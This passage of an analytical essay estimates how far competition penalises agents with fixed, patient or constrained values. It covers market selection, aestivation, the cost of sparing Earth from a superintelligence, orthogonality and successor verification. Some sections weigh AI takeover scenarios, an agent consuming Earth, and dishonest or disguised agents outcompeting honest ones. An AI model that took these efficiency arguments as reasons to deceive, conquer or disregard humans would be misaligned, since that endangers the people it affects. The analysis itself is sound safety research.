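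Blume and Easley also assume that total resources stay below some limit, and warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies traders who differ only in their beliefs and finds that accurate beliefs win if either total resources or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. Relative risk aversion measures how sharply an extra unit of consumption loses value as a person gets richer. If it rises without limit, two traders can disagree more and more about the future and still consume similar amounts.

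This matters for the energy example, in which resources grow by a factor of 20 trillion. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) is closer to that situation. It describes a growing economy in which an investor's survival depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. This is probably because someone who expects to be much richer later has less reason to save now if extra wealth quickly loses its value to them. In this kind of competition, an agent's goals could therefore affect how much it saves even if it didn't value the present more than the future.

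The theorem also depends on how people value consumption over time. In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2013) separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time. In his model, traders with accurate and inaccurate beliefs can both survive, and sometimes the less accurate trader comes to dominate.

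In incomplete markets, where people cannot trade claims on every event, a rational trader can lose almost all its share of wealth by making choices that are best by its own standards. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a market in which some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset. They push up its price, so the rational traders expect poor returns and consume more now. The optimists keep saving and eventually own nearly everything. Incomplete markets seem the more realistic case, because nobody can currently buy insurance against most events in the distant future.

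An agent that cares only about what it owns at the end would avoid part of this trap, because low returns would not tempt it to consume early. But it could still invest badly. Suppose the agent and a rival can each bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin toss that they win 60% of the time. Under the Kelly rule, each would stake 20% of its wealth on every toss, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the agent's goals make it more cautious and it stakes 10%, then after 200 bets it will typically have about 36% as much as a rival that follows the rule. Even if the agent spends nothing, its caution reduces its relative wealth by about as much as spending 1% of its income for 100 e-foldings would.

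Spending too much can also leave an agent exposed to bad luck. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reports a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms maximizing the expected value of their dividends keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses almost surely ruins them. A fixed bill carries a similar risk early in the race. If the clinic takes 5% of starting income and a disaster soon destroys 95% of the builder's wealth, the bill uses up all the remaining income and the builder stops growing. If the builder instead spent 5% of its current income, the bill would fall with its wealth and it could keep growing. Three e-foldings later, the fixed bill would be much safer, because the same disaster would leave the builder about as rich as when it started.

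## Which values can wait and which cannot

The hospital builder can save through the whole race only if hospitals will be worth as much to it at the end as they are now. They will be if it wants to cure as many people as possible, whoever they are, but not if it wants to cure the people who are ill today, because those people will die while it saves.

A value is deferrable if its holder can satisfy it just as well later as now. It is fungible if any suitable resources will do, wherever they are and whoever benefits. Some values also restrict how their holder may expand, whatever it plans to do afterwards. The table sorts values by these properties and estimates roughly how much each kind loses to competition, assuming a race in which the energy supply grows by about 30.6 e-foldings, from its 2025 level to the Sun's whole output.

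| Kind of value | Example | Rough tax |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrable and fungible | As many happy lives as possible, at any time and place | Close to zero |
| Impatient | A pleasant life for oneself, soon | 26% if it takes 1% of income throughout |
| Tied to present beings and places | People now alive, a living culture, the Earth's wildlife | Under a billionth late in the race, possibly most of the holder's share early on |
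| Limits on permitted means | No lying, no conquest | Whatever the forbidden acts would have gained: 50% if they would have doubled the holder's resources |
| Aversion to harm on the way | No suffering workers or probes | 3% to 26% if humane designs cost 1% of income |

Most people hold values of several kinds. A mother might want the future to contain as many happy lives as possible, want her own children to be among them, and refuse to kill anyone to achieve either. Each of these values needs its own estimate of how much is lost to competition.

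Small differences in what someone wants can move a value from one row to another. A person who loves forests might be content if new ones grew on other worlds in a billion years, but a person who loves the Amazon would not. Recordings and a dictionary can preserve a language for later revival, but they are no use to someone who wants parents to keep speaking it to their children. Even for someone who wants many happy lives, resources may be less interchangeable than they look. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the expansion of space will eventually cut clusters of galaxies off from one another. Distant resources are then worth much less to a civilisation that wants all its members to share what they know.

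### Whether waiting brings a reward

Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting could let advanced civilisations do vastly more computation, which they think would benefit nearly all goals. They propose that such civilisations might gather resources and then sleep until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a possible reason why nobody has seen aliens.

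Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must use up to erase one bit of information:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. A computer can avoid many erasures by working reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors or clear memory. It must release the heat from these erasures, and the coldest place naturally available will eventually be the background radiation that fills space. That radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, the radiation will cool to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today.

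The floor also determines when a patient agent should stop waiting. The agent might have reason to stop sooner, because after about 270 billion years quantum effects would cause more trouble than heat. Stopping then would reduce the gain from 10³⁰ to about 300 million, which is still vast. Sandberg and colleagues find that little is lost while waiting, since a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. But this assumes that the agent can turn any mass into energy. If it could use only nuclear fusion, it would lose much of its fuel by letting the stars burn.

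Such a plan requires extreme patience. A 10³⁰-fold gain is worth waiting 1.4 trillion years for only if the agent discounts the future by less than about 5 parts in 100 billion a year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation might pause its minds so that the wait seems instant to them. This would help an agent that dislikes the experience of waiting, but not one that wants things to happen by a certain date.

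Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics. They argue that the basic resource for erasing bits is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from its most disordered state. Erasing one bit of information uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature. For example, if a computer has a hot rock and a cold rock, an engine running between them can move disorder from the computer's memory into the cold rock until both rocks are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase depends on the rocks, not on the temperature of the sky.

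The universe today is full of such imbalances, so a civilisation can use them now without giving up a later bonus, unless it dumps its disorder into the open sky while the sky is still fairly warm. Waiting helps only a civilisation that already controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every imbalance within that matter. The cooling sky would then be its only source of new temperature differences, and using each small difference as it appeared would yield almost nothing compared with waiting and using the whole difference at once. Bennett and colleagues doubt whether even this advantage would hold in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

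Their objection seems right, and Sandberg and colleagues had already noted that an agent could erase bits with naturally ordered matter instead of energy. So the factor of 10³⁰ gives little reason to leave resources idle today. But if an agent with deferrable values can keep its matter from losing negentropy, it still loses nothing by waiting, because a bit of negentropy allows the same erasure now or later. Both groups also agree that such an agent should take control of matter early, which Bennett and colleagues support with the further reason that inert matter could help it exploit the cooling sky.

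### Whether selection favours patience

Agents with impatient values spend resources early, which leaves them less to invest in growth. *Why might the future be good?* predicts that selection will favour patient agents. Sandberg and colleagues similarly suggest that impatient civilisations may never undertake the largest-scale projects.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, doubts that this would help people with values like Christiano's. He models the population as a set of groups that spread at different rates:

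growth of a group's share = its share × (its rate of spread − the average rate)

Suppose that people who share Christiano's values and care about the far future start as 1% of the population. They spread at a rate of 1.5, and everyone else at 1. After ten units of time, they make up about 60% of the population. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the far future but want something Christiano would hate. The fanatics start at 0.2% but spread at 1.8. Christiano's group now peaks at just over 20% and falls back to about 1% by the twentieth unit of time.

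These results follow from rates that Crawford chose as illustrations. He admits that fanatics are unlikely to spread faster forever, but he finds it just as hard to believe that Christiano's group would always outpace every kind of fanatic. Moderates may have better judgement and make more allies. Fanatics recruit well when people are frightened, and they may seize power by means that moderates refuse to use.

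This weakens Christiano's optimism about which values will win, but not his claim about patience, because the fanatics are patient too. The model also allows people to change sides. If agents have fixed goals, fanatics cannot convert them and have to grow faster than them instead, so the model applies mainly to the period before such agents exist.

Crawford has another objection, this one about patience. People who care about the far future have reasons to hesitate before taking drastic steps. More is at stake for them, they know how poorly they can predict the results, and they are unsure which values they would hold after more thought. People who care only about the near future may act sooner and unintentionally change the world for a long time. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

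A decision can have lasting effects without giving more resources to the values behind it, so this example does not show that impatience is a competitive advantage. But a careful agent that stands still while its rival grows by a tenth of an e-folding ends up with about 10% less than the rival. An agent that takes time to reflect before launching probes falls behind in the same way.

Selection also acts on attitudes to risk. *Evolved Desires* argues that it favours creatures that are almost indifferent to risks falling on each of their many relatives separately, but very wary of risks that hit the whole lineage at once. This is a problem for an agent that simply wants the largest expected number of happy lives, because it would risk losing everything for a fair chance of doubling what it has. If it could repeat the even-odds bet that it wins 60% of the time, it would stake all its wealth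 on every toss. After ten tosses its expected wealth would be six times its starting wealth, but the chance that it had any left would be only 0.6%. It could avoid most of this danger by splitting its wealth among many independent bets, but some risks cannot be split, so an agent whose values can wait may still be ruined.

### The two prices of keeping the Earth

Wildlife needs sunlight, so an agent that wants to keep the Earth alive must leave the planet its share of the Sun's output. The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

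(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking a superintelligence to spare that light to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He adds that the man will not hand over the money just because he can afford to. The small size of Earth's share therefore matters only for agents that want to keep the Earth. He also does not expect humans to be able to trade for their sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably produce more of what it wants by using the light itself.

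Letting sunlight reach the Earth would take some engineering. To capture most of the Sun's output, an agent might build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so it would be hard to keep a gap in the swarm lined up with the planet. The collectors' waste heat could also cook the Earth unless the builders aimed it elsewhere. But even if they left open a whole ring, wide enough to let light reach the Earth at every point in its orbit, they would lose only about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output.

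An agent that wants the Sun's matter as well as its light gives up more by leaving the Sun intact. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. An agent confined to this neighbourhood would therefore give up nearly all its matter by sparing the Sun, but one with 100 billion similar stars would give up only one part in 100 billion.

All these figures describe an agent that has already left the Earth. Early in the race, the same commitments look very different:

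| What the agent provides or leaves alone | Power | Compared with the 2025 energy supply | Compared with the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All the energy that people used in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ watts | 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that falls on the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | about 9,000 times as much | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

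The food figure comes from the website's estimate that a person needs about 100 watts to live. If an agent starts with the energy supply of 2025, feeding 8 billion people takes a fixed amount of energy equal to 4% of that supply, which reduces the agent's final holdings by about 4%. If the agent could wait until it had the whole Sun, the share would be negligible, but the Earth would have to survive until then and somebody would have to keep those people alive.

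The period is damaging because industry starts on the Earth and can grow faster by consuming it. The website suggests that an AI could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day, a figure its author gives from memory. If the figure is right for the Earth's land as a whole, the biosphere holds roughly 40 years of energy supply at the 2025 rate, which is less than the Sun gives out in a ten-thousandth of a second.

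Heat sets a tighter limit. If industry released 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm by about 0.6°C, not counting further effects such as melting ice. Industry would reach that level at roughly 60 times the 2025 energy supply, after about four e-foldings. An agent that wanted to protect the climate would then have to move most of its growth into space, with more than 26 e-foldings still to go. A pure expander could keep heating the Earth for as long as growing there was faster than growing in space.

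The early loss therefore comes mostly from delay. If sparing the Earth delays the agent by the time it takes to grow e-fold (about 2.7 times), it ends up with 37% as much as its rival. If the delay is a hundredth of that, it loses only 1%. Faster growth increases the loss from a delay of a given length, but not the loss from a yearly charge on wealth. A month's delay loses the agent about 0.14% when industry grows by 1.7% a year, and about 6% when industry doubles every year.

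Nobody knows how long the delay would be. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources, and that keeping humans alive only as uploads (software copies of their minds) would take perhaps a trillionth. Keeping people alive in their bodies, for example in a shelter, would fall between the two. These estimates are plausible for an agent without close rivals, because a short delay would barely reduce what it could eventually reach. They are probably much too low for an agent racing an equal for the same Sun. The options that use fewer resources also satisfy fewer values, since a shelter would not save wildlife and some people would not regard an upload as the same person.

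If all the competitors agreed to spare the Earth, they would all be delayed and the tax would be close to zero. But a pure expander would comply only if others forced it to.

### Rules about means

Carlsmith points out that a dishonest agent may gain more than an honest one with the same goals and equal patience, because the dishonest agent can lie, cheat and steal whenever that works. Perfect AI alignment would not remove the honest agent's disadvantage. If an AI system has exactly its makers' values and those values forbid lying, it will not lie, even when it could win by lying.

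He makes a similar point about frail humans. An agent that has to protect them has a weakness that some rivals lack, since an enemy can attack or threaten the people it cares about. Better alignment would make the agent protect them more reliably, but they would still be just as fragile.

How much an agent loses by following a rule depends on how often breaking the rule would have helped it grow. If one early conquest would have doubled the agent's resources, refusing leaves it with half of what it could have had, however long the race then lasts. If the agent gives up only 1% of its income by being honest, but does so throughout the race to the Sun's output, it ends up with 26% less than it could have had.

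Rules can also bring benefits. Crawford notes that people willing to compromise and cooperate may gain influence that fanatics do not, and an agent that never lies may be able to make agreements that nobody would offer to a liar, but only if others can tell that it is honest. Carlsmith also warns against relying on the success of liberal societies over the past century. That period covers only a few of the possible political arrangements, and a crueller one that nobody has tried might compete better.

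When an audience member asked whether these arguments could favour either side, Carlsmith conceded that his choice of rival had made his case easier. A rival with bad values might also have rules it refuses to break, or weak creatures it needs to protect, so the two sides' burdens would partly cancel out. A comparison with a pure expander therefore probably overstates how much rules would disadvantage their holders against most real competitors. But the concession helps less if competition keeps producing new rivals, because a single rival with fewer scruples would restore the disadvantage.

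### Harm done on the way

A rule against cruelty applies to its holder's own actions. Someone who hates suffering wants less of it, whoever causes it, and might allow some to prevent more. Carlsmith separately raises the problem that the fastest way to expand might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent that expanded this way could keep its full share of resources and still do great harm by its own standards.

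We do not know whether the workers or probes of an advanced civilisation could suffer. If they do suffer, in proportion to the size of industry, and industry grows at a constant rate, then about 95% of the suffering occurs in the last three e-foldings, because most of the workers exist then. If humane designs reduced income by 1%, using them throughout the race would reduce the agent's final holdings by 26%. Using them only for the last three e-foldings would prevent 95% of the suffering and reduce final holdings by 3%. An agent that wanted less suffering might choose to wait, but one with an absolute rule against cruelty could not.

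With no humane designs, the total suffering during the race would equal what the finished industry would cause in one e-folding time, which is ten years at a growth rate of 10% a year. Someone who believes that happiness can make up for suffering might accept this in exchange for billions of years of good lives, while someone who believes that nothing can make up for it might wish that nobody expanded at all. But staying out of the race would not prevent the suffering if a rival took the same resources and used less humane designs.

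## Whether fixed goals slow learning and adaptation

The estimates so far assume that the hospital builder learns as fast as its rival, which may be wrong. People often do a job better once they love it, and a company that drops its founder's mission can pursue whatever is most profitable. If agents whose goals change to suit their circumstances find better opportunities, fixing a goal puts an agent at a disadvantage even if it spends nothing on that goal.

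The usual reply is that an agent can change its plans and skills while keeping its final goal fixed. If shipping pays best, the hospital builder can learn navigation, buy a fleet and train crews who care only about ships. It will sell the fleet when shipping stops paying. A company that had come to value ships for their own sake might keep them too long, so a goal that adapts can also leave its holder attached to a business that no longer pays.

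### Two forms of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any goal that an agent could work towards, which excludes contradictory goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no extra complexity or inefficiency beyond what the difficulty of the goal itself requires.

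Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to grow food. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions about which plans produce the most paperclips, so it should be able to answer them equally well.

He uses the same reasoning against the worry that such an agent would lack curiosity and neglect electromagnetism. Anyone who raises this worry believes that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips. An agent at least as good at planning as that person would see that too, and would study it.

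How much of a disadvantage these values impose depends on whether the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is true. The weak form could be true even if every paperclip maker thought half as fast as an agent that valued only expansion, but the paperclip makers would then lose badly. Yudkowsky's argument for the strong form is convincing when an agent can foresee what learning will bring, but less convincing for discoveries that nobody could have planned. An agent can set aside time for aimless study, or even give itself a taste for novelty, but it then has to keep that taste from displacing its original goal.

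### Whether goals move with intelligence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge as intelligence rises. She thinks greater intelligence changes what agents want without fully determining it, because agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that thought does not change.

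One of her arguments is that very intelligent agents rarely have very muddled goals, because intelligent agents tend to repair inconsistent preferences. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until the agent had no money. She also argues that when people reflect, they notice similarities between cases they had treated differently, and often adjust their values to match.

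Another argument is that we cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by observing its behaviour. Suppose one traveller thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, while another thinks the two are equally likely but minds getting wet twice as much as the first does. They will carry umbrellas on the same days. Taylor shows algebraically that a difference in desires can always offset a difference in probabilities in this way, and she concludes that if learning changes beliefs, it will be hard to find a separate component that learning never changes.

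These are good reasons to expect an agent's goals to change while it is still confused, but weaker reasons to expect fixed goals to put it at a competitive disadvantage. Once an agent has made its preferences consistent, the penny-charging trader gives it no further reason to change them. An observer may also be unsure what is belief and what is goal, but that doesn't prevent a designer from storing the two separately.

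Taylor replies to that last point that simple designs with separate beliefs and goals tend to fail when they have enough computing power. While searching through possible programs, such a system may find one that is a better agent than itself, and that program may take over and pursue its own ends. AI researchers call these programs optimization daemons. One reader was confident that an agent could build something like an immune system against them. If so, the agent might keep its goal but would have to spend resources on the immune system.

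Nobody has measured how closely goals depend on intelligence. On a scale from 0 degrees (complete convergence) to 90 degrees (complete independence), Taylor's rough guess is 3 and another reader's is 60, though Taylor says it is unclear what question she is answering.

### Whether selection favours a love of intelligence

A writer called lumpenspace goes further in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Nick Land. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence does not make an agent moral and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. But among agents that compete and improve themselves, lumpenspace expects an advantage for those whose goals are served directly by becoming more intelligent.

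The essay argues that a paperclip maximiser has extra work to do. It must learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else, keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. An agent devoted to intelligence avoids some of this work. The essay also cites human history as evidence, because an inherited urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation that fills the universe.

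Some readers replied that orthogonality was never a claim about competition. Yudkowsky's entry describes it as a claim about which designs are possible, and one reader thought it obvious that competition produces some goals more often than others. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes defenders of the thesis for arguing about what is possible and then relying on a much stronger claim about what is likely.

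The distinction is correct, but it does not settle how much a value-stable agent loses. If somebody can build such an agent to be nearly as efficient as a pure expander, selection will favor the expander only slightly. If every design within reach is much less efficient, the existence of a better one among all possible minds does not help. The essay makes it plausible that keeping a narrow goal takes some effort, but it does not estimate how much. If that effort is fixed, it would become negligible relative to the agent's resources as the agent grew.

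The human evidence is also weak, because humans could not keep their goals fixed. The essay suggests that an agent clever enough to conquer everything would notice that its goal was an accident of training. But one reader pointed out that people know evolution gave them their values and still care about those values.

A love of intelligence could be a handicap. Ants are very successful without much of it, and a reader argued that thinking uses energy, so once cleverness stops bringing in new resources, selection favours the simplest agent that can do the job. The winners might then be rather stupid agents that only expand. lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with humans to control the universe, and that intelligence is the capacity to think hard when it helps, not a habit of thinking hard all the time. That seems right, but the hospital builder can also think exactly as much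 as is useful. An agent that loved thought for its own sake would keep thinking after it stopped being useful, and would fall behind like any other agent that uses resources early on something other than growth.

The real crux, according to lumpenspace, is that one agent with a narrow goal might win early and then prevent all further competition. In the essay, lumpenspace argues that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully predict. In the discussion, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds without escaping selection, and that a dominant power either keeps becoming more capable or breaks up, after which competition resumes among its parts.

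This is a good argument that a sole ruler needs intelligence, but a much weaker one that the ruler must want intelligence for its own sake. The empires also depended on people whose goals nobody could fix, whereas an AI might keep its goals fixed. lumpenspace says that the essay's view would be wrong if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. The essay reports no contest between the two kinds of agent, so the advantage it predicts is a conjecture.

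### What a small loss of efficiency costs

In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano suggested several ways a fixed goal might put an agent at a small but lasting disadvantage. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which spread only because they are good at spreading. The agent may have to work constantly to restrain them, whereas an agent with simpler wants could let its own character change. Some useful learning methods may also naturally optimize for sensory signals, so that redirecting them towards anything in the outside world uses a constant fraction of the agent's resources. Christiano did not claim that any of this is true. He mainly argued that nobody understands the subject well enough to be 99% confident in orthogonality.

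Yudkowsky asked whether an agent that thought 95% as efficiently as its rivals, with equally good technology, would be at a disadvantage in colonising other galaxies. Christiano called such a gap regrettable but far from catastrophic. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of two. A good project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. After allowing for other factors, such as the chance that the good project is in little danger of losing anyway, he estimated the loss at perhaps tenths of a percent.

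A constant handicap can matter much more in a race of steady growth, because it compounds. The table shows some possible effects of the same 5% loss over the 30.6 e-foldings of growth from the 2025 energy supply to the Sun's output.

| Effect of thinking 5% less efficiently | Share of the rival's holdings kept | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is 5% slower throughout | 22% | 78% |
| Growth is 0.5% slower, because thinking is only a tenth of what limits it | 86% | 14% |
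| The agent has a 48% chance of winning a single contest for everything | 92% on average | 8% |
| None, because the technology is complete and growth depends on other things | 100% | 0% |

The last row fits Yudkowsky's example best. By the time probes leave for other galaxies, both sides may have the best technology that physics allows, and a slightly slower mind does not necessarily build a slower probe. The first row better fits an earlier period, when clever management or invention determines how fast industry grows. A small loss of mental efficiency therefore matters most while technology is still improving, which is also when agents have the most reason to redesign themselves.

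### Checking a smarter successor

Goals are easier to preserve in an exact copy of an agent than in a redesigned successor, which may think in new ways. An agent that cares about hospitals needs to know that its successor will care about them too before switching to the new design, while an agent indifferent to goal drift can switch at once.

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky accepts that orthogonality would be in trouble if it were especially difficult, for all but some favoured goal, to work out which successors would keep that goal. If the difficulty were the same for every goal, the thesis would still hold. Two agents that both insisted on checking would be delayed equally, so neither would gain an advantage. But the hospital builder could still fall behind a rival that did not check.

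Until growth ends, an agent that plans to build hospitals later behaves just like one that only wants to expand. A successor that had lost all interest in hospitals could pass every test of its behaviour for the whole race, so the older agent has to examine how the successor works.

It cannot do this by working out every decision in advance, because a successor whose decisions it could fully predict would not be much smarter than it is. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that he will probably beat her, provided she is right that he wants to win. Researchers call the problem of trusting a smarter reasoner without being able to predict its decisions Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noted how hard it is to write about characters much smarter than their author.

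A very cautious agent might demand a mathematical proof that its successor will act well. If the successor acts only after proving that an action serves the goal, the older agent would like to reason that the action will serve the goal because everything the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can establish that everything it proves is true. The older agent can therefore justify this kind of trust only in a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Over many redesigns, each successor would be able to prove less than the one before it.

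Researchers have tried to get round this by studying "tiling" agents, which can approve successors like themselves, one after another. Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 they could specify agents that reflect on themselves, keep their goals stable and cope with uncertainty about mathematics. These specifications work for any goal, which supports orthogonality. But the computing time they need grows roughly as a double exponential in the size of the statements considered. If a statement of n symbols took 2^(2^n) steps, five symbols would take about 4 billion steps and ten symbols about 10³⁰⁸. The specifications suggest that stable goals are possible in principle, but they are far too slow to show that checking takes little computation.

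Real agents would probably settle for strong evidence instead of proof. They would also only need to check changes to the parts that plan and choose, because a better solar panel or rocket engine has no goals.

A check also costs less than its length suggests, because the agent can keep growing with its old design while it waits:

e-foldings lost = time spent checking × (new growth rate − old growth rate)

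Suppose that 20 redesigns raise the growth rate in equal steps from 2% to 70% a year, and that each check takes a month. If the agent can buy or copy every new design as soon as its rival has it, the agent is always a month behind. It loses about 0.06 e-foldings (0.68 ÷ 12), which is a tax of about 5.5%. The number of redesigns makes no difference in this case, because more steps between the same two growth rates would each be smaller.

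The result is much worse if each design must build on the one before it, because the delays add up. The agent is one month late with the first redesign, two months late with the second and 20 months late with the last. It loses about 0.6 e-foldings, which makes the tax about 45%.

The agent might reasonably respond to that loss by checking less carefully. If each check took a week instead of a month, the loss would fall to about 13%. Suppose the month-long checks are perfect, but each week-long check has a 1% chance of missing a lost goal. With week-long checks, the goal would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 redesigns. On average, the holdings still serving the original goal would equal 71% of the rival's holdings, compared with 55% under month-long checks. An agent that wanted to maximize the average number of hospitals built would choose the week-long checks and accept an 18% chance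 that nobody builds any.

These costs end when technology stops improving, because there are no better designs left to check. The builder never catches up, but it stops falling further behind. An agent may have to guard against the internal processes Christiano describes, however, for as long as it keeps learning. If guarding took 1% of income for the whole race to the Sun's output, it would cost another 26%.

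### When others can see what an agent wants

An agent's goals can also affect how its rivals treat it. For example, a visible desire for revenge can deter attackers. Economists study such effects in models where people's preferences determine how they act, but only the resulting payoffs determine whose preferences spread. In one such model, from *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007), randomly matched pairs play a game and may or may not see each other's preferences.

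They prove that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which roughly means that the players could not do better on average by all playing differently. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could raise their own payoff by acting differently while the others did not change.

A small game shows why visibility matters. Two neighbours meet once, and each chooses whether to keep a truce or raid the other. If both keep the truce, each gains 3 units of resources. If both raid, each gains 1. If only one raids, the raider gains 4 and the victim gains nothing.

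A pure expander always raids, since raiding gains it one more unit whatever its neighbour does. A pacifist never raids. A reciprocator wants resources too, but dislikes raiding a peaceful neighbour as much as it would dislike losing 3 units. It therefore prefers to keep the truce with anyone who will keep it, and to raid anyone who will not. With visible goals, and with reciprocators trusting each other, the agents gain the following amounts:

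| | From meeting an expander | From meeting a reciprocator | From meeting a pacifist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reciprocator | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pacifist | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If half the population are expanders and half are reciprocators, the expanders gain 1 unit per meeting and the reciprocators gain 2 on average. The reciprocators' unwillingness to exploit others helps them grow, so their tax is negative. The pacifists' gentler goals hurt them, because expanders can see that they are safe to rob. In a population with equal numbers of all three, robbing pacifists raises the expanders' average gain to 2, though reciprocators still do best, with about 2.3.

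The advantage disappears when goals are hidden. When half the population are expanders and half are reciprocators, the reciprocators still risk keeping the truce, because they do so whenever they expect more than a third of their neighbours to keep it. They now gain 1.5 units on average, while expanders gain 2.5. As expanders spread, the reciprocators eventually start raiding too, and everyone gains 1 unit.

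Even partial visibility can change this. Dekel and colleagues find that a tiny chance of seeing another's preferences can make some inefficient equilibria unstable. In the game above, suppose that reciprocators raid strangers but keep the truce when they recognise each other, which happens in 1% of their meetings. They gain 1.02 units on average from meeting each other and 1 from meeting expanders, so they slowly spread. *A Note on Evolution of Preferences* shows that all strict Nash equilibria (those in which any change of action would leave a player worse off) remain stable if players receive signals that reveal almost nothing about each other's preferences, however often they receive them. Seeing an agent's goals clearly on rare occasions may therefore promote peace more than constantly receiving vague information about them.

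An agent that postpones everything it wants gains nothing from this kind of visibility. During the race, the hospital builder ranks outcomes only by how many resources it gets, so it raids whenever an expander would, and reciprocators have no reason to spare it. It is at no disadvantage to an expander, but it misses the gains from peace. To get them, it would need to bind itself to keep the truce with others who keep it. It could do this and still want hospitals, if its neighbours could verify the rule and verify that the hospital builder could not later remove it.

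An agent that freely changes its goals would find it harder to prove what it will want later, because its current goals may not last. Fixed goals could therefore be an advantage in making agreements, as long as others can tell them from faked ones. In the game, an expander would have good reason to pose as a reciprocator, because if it succeeded it would gain 4 units from a real reciprocator instead of 1.

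## Whether stable goals can arrive early enough

In the example so far, the hospital builder starts competing with a fixed goal and a plan that runs to the end. Nobody can build such an agent yet, and companies, governments and AI systems are already competing. If competition removes a value before anyone can build an AI that keeps it fixed, an AI built later will keep whatever replaced that value.

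A reader commenting on Christiano's 2013 essay pointed out that people would have to build far-sighted agents with stable values before much more evolution took place, and give them whatever altruistic values people still had by then. The agents would also have to survive among rivals that planned less far ahead and let their values drift.

Christiano acknowledged the danger but put the probability that people would cope above 50% and below 90%, mainly because he thought that everyone wants the same outcome and that nobody yet understands the obstacles well enough to be confident they are too hard. The reader doubted that everyone wanted the same outcome, since many AI researchers seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs, which mix many rules of thumb instead of working backwards from a goal. That doubt now looks justified, because companies build AI agents from language models, which learn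 from text and feedback, and nobody writes down the agents' terminal goals in a form that a computer could check.

They also disagreed about whether value-stable planners would survive competition. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that the value-stable planners people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive alongside other designs, even if one of them could last as a ruler without competitors.

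Christiano's point is about the end of the race and the reader's is about the beginning, so both could be right. Suppose that early value-stable agents grow 10% more slowly than their rivals until better engineering removes the handicap. The tax depends on how much growth happens before then:

| Rivals' growth before the handicap ends | Time at 1.7% growth a year | Time if industry doubles every year | Tax |
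|---|---|---|---|
| 1 e-folding | about 59 years | 1.4 years | 10% |
| 3 e-foldings | about 180 years | 4.3 years | 26% |
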